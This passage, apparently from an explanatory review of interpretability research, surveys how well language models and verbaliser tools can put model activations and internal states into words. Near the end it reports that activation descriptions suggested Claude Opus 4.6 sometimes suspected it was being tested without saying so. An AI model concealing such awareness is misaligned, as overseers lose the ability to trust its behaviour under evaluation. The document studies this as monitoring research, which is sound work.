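Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, examined that gap. Suppose the original model answers A with a hint and B without it, so the training label is "the answer would change to B". During training, the model's behaviour drifts until it answers B in both cases. The model will still predict a change if it has only memorized its labels, but not if its explanations follow its current behaviour.

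The explanations mostly matched the model's new behaviour rather than the old labels. When the two disagreed and the explanation matched one of them, it matched the new behaviour 79 percent of the time for hints, 82 percent for judgments of moral stories, and 63 percent for refusals of requests. This happened only when the researchers also penalized the model for drifting too far from its original answers; without the penalty, the explanations fitted the old labels better.

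Guo and colleagues think the effect requires labels that stay roughly true of the model as it learns. They tested this by generating new labels at every step and making a fixed share of them correct. The effect appeared when at least 70 percent were correct and vanished at 60 percent or below. But a weaker effect remained when all the labels came from a Llama model whose correct explanations agreed with Qwen's on only 53 percent of the questions. The threshold therefore can't fully explain the effect, and the researchers report further counter-evidence from changes to the learning rate.

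They also taught a model to answer nonsense questions, about which it could have had no prior opinion, without giving it explanations for them. The model still correctly predicted the effect of removing the hint for 90.5 percent of these questions. A model without the nonsense training predicted the first model's behaviour only at chance. The first model's explanations therefore extended to behaviour that its explanation training had not covered.

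Patching also suggests that the answer and the explanation share computation here. Changes to activations that shifted the answer tended to shift the explanation too, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. Some correlation is inevitable because the request for an explanation repeats the whole original question. The model may also make its prediction by internally working out how it would answer without the hint. That would still use its own workings, but it is a narrower skill than describing how it reached an answer.

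### Access to the information, and the open question of notation

In all of these experiments, reports improved while the questions stayed in the same words. The models already had the vocabulary, since even the unfaithful ones usually filled in the five numbers in the right format. Qwen3-14B became a better reporter when training had to store the preferences in earlier layers, and GPT-4o did so after practising on other characters. The obstacle in these cases was getting the information to the part of the network that writes the report. (Models also often fail to report changes that researchers make directly to their activations, where access is again in doubt.)

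If a preference appears too late in the network for the report to use it, rewording the question should not help much, but nobody has tested this prediction. Every model read numbers with units, such as "37.0 decibels", and answered with numbers. A model trained on descriptions such as "very quiet" might store the preference in an earlier layer, because it already processes descriptions of taste in the parts of the network it uses for language. It might equally store the preference in the same layer as the models trained on numbers.

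An easy first test would be to ask the checkpoint from step 1,000, in plain words, whether Samsa prefers a quiet machine or a noisy one. This checkpoint makes good choices but gives poor numerical reports. If its verbal answers matched its choices much better than its numbers do, the format of the report would be part of the problem. To test the format of the input as well, researchers could train one copy of the model on numbers and another on descriptions until both chose equally well, then question each copy in both notations. This would show whether the format affects where the model stores the preference or how it processes the question.

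## Translating activations into words

Samsa's taste for noise is a lasting product of training, so a model can report it without describing anything happening inside it at that moment. Describing momentary activations is a different task. Researchers can change the activations and ask the model what it notices, or give the activations to a second model to describe.

### Injecting a concept

Lindsey tested whether nine Claude models could detect and name a concept added to their activations. To get a vector for "dust", he recorded a model's activations just before it answered the request "Tell me about dust", and subtracted its average activations for the same request about other words. He then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into its activations, added the vector at one layer, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

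Because Lindsey chose the concept he injected, he knew what a true report would be. He requires a report to be accurate, to depend on the state it describes, and to be influenced by that state entirely inside the network. He also requires the model to have registered the state before putting it into words. Suppose someone stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The model may begin with "I am thinking about", as the question invites, and then add "love" because that is now the likeliest word. The sentence is true, but the model didn't recognize its state before completing the sentence. A model is less likely to succeed this way when asked whether it has an injected thought, because a tendency to say "love" doesn't by itself produce a "yes". Lindsey considers a correct answer to that question only indirect evidence that the model registered its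 state first.

Another Claude model judged the replies. To count as a success, a reply had to be coherent and say yes before naming the right concept. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 percent of trials at the best injection strength and layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one, so D is about 0.2.

The model often missed weak injections, while strong ones dominated its replies. After an injection of "ocean", it denied detecting a thought but then remarked that the ocean was calm, so the concept had influenced its output without appearing in its self-report.

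The vectors might also have made the model more likely to answer yes to any question. To test this, Lindsey injected them while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answered no, and it did not say yes more often. He also injected a concept while models read an unrelated sentence. All the models named the concept and copied the sentence at rates well above chance, so they did not simply mistake the injection for text.

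In another experiment, Lindsey wrote the out-of-place word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply, and the model later called it an accident. When he also injected the vector for bread into the activations before that word, the model accepted the word as intentional. The text was the same both times, so the model's report depended on its activations. But the second report was false, because Lindsey had written the word.

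### Eight open models and three controls

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, applied stricter controls to eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, and made over 78,000 measurements. In each test, a model received a question from an existing benchmark, such as a school arithmetic problem. Ferrara altered one part of its computation, for example by setting activations to zero or rescaling them, and asked whether anything had changed. He compared the answers with three controls:

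- *Sham runs.* The model gets the same questions, but nothing is different inside it.
- *Random perturbations.* Ferrara shifts the activations in a random direction, ideally by enough to disturb the output equally. A model that reports these shifts just as often is noticing general disturbance, not the particular alteration.
- *A text-only observer.* An unaltered copy of the model sees only the visible text. Anything it can work out requires no access to the activations.

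Let H be the share of altered runs in which a model reports a change, and F the share of sham runs in which it does so. One measure of how well its reports separate the two is

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area below it, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The other measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen altered run gets a higher detection score than a randomly chosen sham run, with ties counting as half. For plain yes-or-no answers this comes to

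AUROC = 0.5 + (H − F)/2,

and H − F is simply D. Two invented models show how the measures behave.

| Invented model | Says yes, altered runs | Says yes, sham runs | d′ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says yes | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Says yes selectively | 84% | 50% | 1.0 | 0.67 |

The model that always says yes detects every alteration but has a D of 0, like the one that always claimed the textbook procedure. (Strictly, z is infinite at 100 percent, so a standard correction moves extreme rates slightly inwards. Two equal rates stay equal, and d′ is still 0.)

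Some of the real models were nearly as uninformative. Qwen2.5-7B reported no change in every readable answer, whether or not there had been one. Mistral-7B reported a change in 94.9 percent of altered runs and 89.5 percent of sham runs. The largest set of tests had 11,216 pairs of runs with these two models. The AUROC was 0.5007, and the data rule out an advantage over guessing of more than 0.15 percentage points. When Ferrara counted unreadable answers as showing no detection instead of dropping them, d′ went from slightly positive (0.004) to negative (−0.122).

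The evidence covering all eight models is more limited, at 508 pairs. The pooled d′ was 0.0000, with an interval from −0.041 to 0.043. Results for individual models were erratic. For example, Mistral's d′ was 0.37 on 74 pairs but 0.02 on 3,646. Another 19,520 measurements on three of the models, including some with altered attention heads or altered layers at six depths, also showed no reliable detection.

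Phi-4's reports did vary with the type of intervention. It reported a change in 58.0 percent of runs with a random perturbation but only 29.5 percent with the targeted alteration, and its AUROC implies a rate of about 32 percent in sham runs. Ferrara suggests that the models were responding to disturbance in general. For Phi-4, he matched only the size of the random vectors, not their effect, so they may have disturbed the model more than the targeted alteration did.

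### Information that doesn't reach the answer

The altered activations did contain the information needed for a correct report. Ferrara trained a probe on 144 sets of activations to tell altered runs from sham runs. On 48 other sets, it was right 95.8 percent of the time for Qwen2.5-7B and 75.0 percent for Mistral-7B. Probes at later layers made no errors. As with nesting depth in the bracket models, a probe could read information that had little effect on the output.

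He also trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to report such alterations, using 400 altered and 400 sham examples. It then classified 100 new altered and 100 new sham runs without a mistake (AUROC nearly 1.0). But the new runs used the same kind of alteration at the same place in the network, so the model may have learned to detect only that. Training had also improved reports of learned preferences.

Ferrara concludes that the failure occurs between the internal state and the words. This is plausible, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to the untrained models. Both the probe and the trained copy had labelled examples of alterations. Nothing has taught an untrained model to connect such a state with the words "something changed", and it may have no baseline for its normal activations.

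Qwen2.5-7B always answered "no change", but its average stated confidence in that answer was 0.620 when there had been an alteration and 0.858 when there had not. Confidence alone separated the two kinds of run with an AUROC of 0.647. The alteration could have lowered confidence directly by disturbing the network, without the model recognizing the change. The AUROC was also the highest of eight such scores, and Ferrara did not correct for having selected it.

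### Why the two studies disagree

If each of Opus 4.1's successes counts as a "yes", its D of 0.2 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.60, which is modest but far above 0.5007. The experiments differ in at least four ways that could explain the gap.

Lindsey injected concepts that have names, whereas Ferrara removed or distorted activity, which left no particular concept to name. The closest comparison in Lindsey's data is the injection of random vectors, which Opus 4.1 detected in 9 of 100 trials, and only when they were much stronger than the concept vectors. A 9% detection rate with no false alarms would give an AUROC of about 0.545, so having a nameable concept probably explains part of the difference between the two studies' results.

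The models also differ. Opus 4 and 4.1 did best among the Claude models, and versions that had only the initial training on text showed no net ability. Ferrara's largest model has 15 billion parameters. The ability may therefore depend on scale, or on the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

Lindsey's figure comes from the best combination of layer and strength he found, whereas Ferrara tested most models at one layer and one strength. Lindsey also told the model in his prompt that thoughts might be injected. When he asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the rate of "yes" answers from 20 to 42 percent, but only 2 of the 50 replies suggested that it had recognized the concept.

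The results are therefore compatible. A large model told to look for an injected thought can sometimes identify a strong, nameable one, while smaller models don't report less specific changes. Researchers could test which difference matters by injecting nameable concepts into the open models with all of Ferrara's controls. That experiment would still test reports of a state that researchers had imposed, and a model that can identify an injected concept like "dust" may be unable to describe how it adds 36 and 59.

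### Passing activations to a second model

The other approach uses a second model, the verbaliser, to answer questions about the activations of the model under study, the target. The target doesn't have to report anything. Suppose the target reads "United States". Researchers copy its activations and insert them into the verbaliser where the activations for ordinary words would go. The verbaliser's prompt asks a question, such as what the country's currency is, and the verbaliser writes an answer one token at a time. The verbaliser is often a copy of the target, so that it processes the inserted activations in a similar way.

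If the verbaliser answers "dollar", the target may have been representing the currency, or the verbaliser may have decoded only "United States" and supplied the currency from its training. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested how often the second explanation would be enough to account for the answer.

Li and colleagues studied two methods. Patchscopes inserts the activations from one token into the verbaliser, which needs no training if it is a copy of the target. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) inserts the activations from every token at one layer and trains the verbaliser to answer questions about them. The researchers used six sets of factual questions to compare both methods with an ordinary copy of the model that got the original text and the question but no activations.

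| Model | Patchscopes | LIT | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | 64% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 27% | 61% | 68% |

A verbaliser can therefore match its usual score on this benchmark without any access to the target. Patchscopes did worst even though the scoring favoured it. It produced one answer for each layer of the verbaliser and got the point if any of them was right.

This doesn't prove that the verbalisers ignored the activations, which were their only source for the country's name. The researchers therefore checked whether the text could be recovered from the activations. They trained another model to reconstruct a passage from the target's activations, then gave the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama in place of the original. The Llama's average accuracy over the six sets was again 64 percent, so a verbaliser could do as well as LIT by working out what the target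 had read and answering the question itself.

### Facts that only the target knows

A better test uses facts that the verbaliser can't have learned. Li and her co-authors trained target models on biographies of fictional people, then used a verbaliser that had not been trained on them. In one version, traits such as country and favourite food fitted the person's name. In another, they shuffled the traits among the people, and in a third they invented both the names and the traits. The table gives the accuracy with Llama on questions about each person's country.

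| What the target learned | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traits that fit the names | 36% | 17% | 72% |
| Shuffled traits | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| Invented names and traits | 0% | 0% | 0% |

LIT's 72 percent is weak evidence of successful translation, given the result in the row below it. When the traits were shuffled, the target learned the new facts just as it had learned the old ones, but the verbaliser's answers fitted the original, stereotypical traits better than the new ones.

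The zeros are harder to interpret. The target knew the facts about the invented people, since it could answer questions about them, but it may not have represented those facts in the particular activations that the researchers copied. In a related test with 200 invented people, a probe did about as well as LIT, at 18 to 38 percent depending on the trait, so the information in those activations may have been weak to begin with.

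The reverse experiment avoids this problem. The researchers trained the verbaliser, but not the target, on the invented facts, so a faithful translation of the target's activations would not have contained them. LIT still gave the "right" answer 12 to 45 percent of the time. It averaged 27 percent over the six traits, compared with 24 percent when the target had been trained on the facts too. Each trait had at most ten possible values, so some of these answers were probably correct by chance. But if descriptions are equally accurate whether or not the target was trained on the facts, they don't distinguish between the two cases, and D is about zero.

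Li and colleagues tested models with 8 billion parameters, mostly on factual questions, and they don't claim that verbalisers are useless. They suggest looking for inputs to which the target and the verbaliser respond differently. If the target's activations move the verbaliser's answer towards the target's, the description must depend on the target.

### Activation oracles

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained LIT-style verbalisers on a wider range of tasks, including classification and predicting the text around an activation. They found that more varied training consistently improved performance, even on tests very unlike the training data.

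One test resembles the suggestion by Li and her co-authors. The researchers trained a target model to play a game in which it hints at a secret word, such as "tree", without ever saying it. The oracle read the target's activations and named both the goal and the word. The word did not appear in the conversation, so reconstructing the text would not directly reveal it. However, if the activations came from a passage full of hints about leaves and branches, a verbaliser could reconstruct the hints and infer the word from them. To know how much the activations added, one would have to give the same passage to a text-only model.

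*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) acknowledges that this possibility makes oracles hard to evaluate. It proposes using better training conversations, text written by the target model, and activations from several layers and positions at once. These changes only partly solve the problem. According to the paper, the largest improvements will probably come from a better basic training task.

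### Rebuilding the activation from its description

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers, and nobody has an answer key for what an activation represents. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by checking whether the description is good enough to recover the activation. One copy of the target turns an activation h into text. Another copy, cut off at the layer that h came from, turns the text back into an activation ĥ. Training rewards both for making ĥ close to h. The score is

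1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²),

where h̄ is the average activation. A description that says nothing specific scores 0, and one that allows perfect reconstruction scores 1. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A description can score highly without being true. The researchers point out that nothing in the objective requires the description to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. They keep it readable by starting from models trained to summarize the text that the target had read so far, and those summaries alone scored about 0.3 to 0.4. Some of the later gain could also come from describing the text in more detail. Because the reconstructor consists of the target's own early layers, a description that quoted the input word for word would let it repeat much of the original computation. So this method may have the same weakness as the verbalisers, even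 if its score is excellent.

For that reason, the case studies add other checks. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The description of its activations at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit, the rhyme the model went on to use, though someone reading the line might guess this too. The researchers then edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They reconstructed activations from both versions and added the difference to the target's activations. The model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house" instead. The edit worked about half the time, and some of the endings were odd, but the result is good evidence that part of the description corresponded to something the model used.

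In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Descriptions of its activations suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. They could not have identified that cause from the input text.

The descriptions also contain false details. For a passage about a dynasty, a description might name a king whom the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that the general theme is usually right, and that claims are more likely to be true if they recur at neighbouring tokens, so they read the descriptions for themes. Themes may be enough to generate hypotheses about a model's behaviour, but they would be a poor way to grade a self-report as specific as "I carried the 1".

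Sometimes there is no independent record to check a description against. The descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 occasionally suspected it was being tested without saying so in its output. The researchers couldn't confirm any single case, so they compared groups of inputs. The descriptions mentioned testing more often for evaluation transcripts than for real conversations, and less often after the researchers made the test inputs more realistic. This comparison checks whether the descriptions distinguish between these groups, but an outside reader would also suspect a test less often when the inputs were more realistic.

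### Activations that are ready to become words

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, puts activations into words without asking a second model for a description. It measures an activation's effect on the model's later output, averaged over many contexts, as MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains. (A Jacobian is a table of how strongly each output responds to a small change in each input.) If a pattern of activity tends to make the model more likely to output "France" later, the lens labels the pattern "France". Wang, He and their co-authors described intermediate states in a similar way.

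Each label stands for a measured effect on what the model writes, so defining a label already involves checking it. The method also uses no verbaliser, which could add facts of its own. But the effect is averaged over many contexts, so the label may be wrong in a particular one. An activation can also make a word more likely later without having contributed to the answer a user is asking about.

The researchers call the set of patterns found this way the J-space. They compare it to the brain's "global workspace", a proposed system that makes some information available for report and deliberate reasoning while most processing remains inaccessible. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, note that the J-space lies in a band of intermediate layers. This would fit Atkinson and colleagues' finding that models reported preferences better when training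 stored them early enough, although that work used different models and a different method.

If a model can put only some of its activity into words, it may be unable to report the rest faithfully, however the question is phrased. Researchers could examine this with Claude's sum by checking whether the J-space includes the rough estimate "near 92" or only the final 95. *J-Space*, an independent explainer on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model, so researchers outside Anthropic could try such tests.

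### Decoding reasoning that was never in words

Some models, called latent reasoning models, reason in several steps without writing them down. After each forward pass, the model feeds its final activations back in as the next input instead of choosing a word. The steps follow one another as in a chain of thought, but they consist of numbers. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, tried to turn these steps into readable equations. They trained two small models, GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B, with two methods, Coconut and CODI, each with six hidden steps.

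The researchers first checked whether the hidden steps mattered. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer with all six steps removed, so decoding them would have explained very little. One set was ProsQA, the planning task on which Qwen2.5-32B's internal state and written reasoning had rarely agreed. The models did need the steps on arithmetic word problems, so the researchers decoded only the steps from those problems.

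Dilgren and Wiegreffe converted each of a model's hidden steps into the ten vocabulary items closest to it. In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes to solve a crossword and 5 to solve a sudoku, and she solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The numbers 30, 40 and 70 appeared in the same order as in the written solution, 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70. When models answered correctly, the researchers found a complete known solution in 65 to 93 percent of cases, depending on the model, if they let numbers from the question fill gaps. They found solutions taken from other problems in only 2 to 8 percent of cases, so the lists were not long enough to match just any solution.

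This search requires knowing the solution in advance. To remove this requirement, the researchers took the top number at each hidden step and looked for a calculation that could have produced it. They tested each candidate by changing a number in the question, making three such changes per step. For example, if a step really computes 10 × 3, changing the 10 to 11 should turn its 30 into 33.

| Changes that had to give the predicted number | Correct answers with a verified solution |
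|---|---|
| At least one of three | 93% |
| At least two of three | 84% |
| All three | 67% |

These figures are for GPT-2 Small trained with Coconut, the most readable of the four models. With the larger Llama, Coconut's rate was up to 49 points lower. In the GPT-2 model, the rate was up to 62 points lower for wrong answers than for correct ones. Dilgren and Wiegreffe conclude that they can verify a solution for a majority of correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones, although they once describe the share for correct answers as "nearly a majority".

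They suggest that a model skips steps when it gets a problem wrong. But the check also makes wrong answers harder to verify, because a model that calculates badly may follow the decoded steps and still miss the predicted number after a change by making another mistake. The low rate therefore doesn't show that the model reasoned in a different, unreadable way.

Few of the other translations face such a strict test, because an equation predicts an exact number for a case the researchers haven't yet looked at, while a theme such as "playful verse about an animal" fits many states. Changing the numbers in the question shows that a hidden step changes with them, but not that the answer depends on that step. Patching the step would test whether it does. Both training methods also used written solutions, which may be why the hidden steps resemble them so closely.

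The method also works only if each number in the question and the solution is a single token, because the researchers match each hidden step to one vocabulary item. If Carmen's times were written out in words that take several tokens, the model might compute the same sum, but the researchers could not read it with this method.
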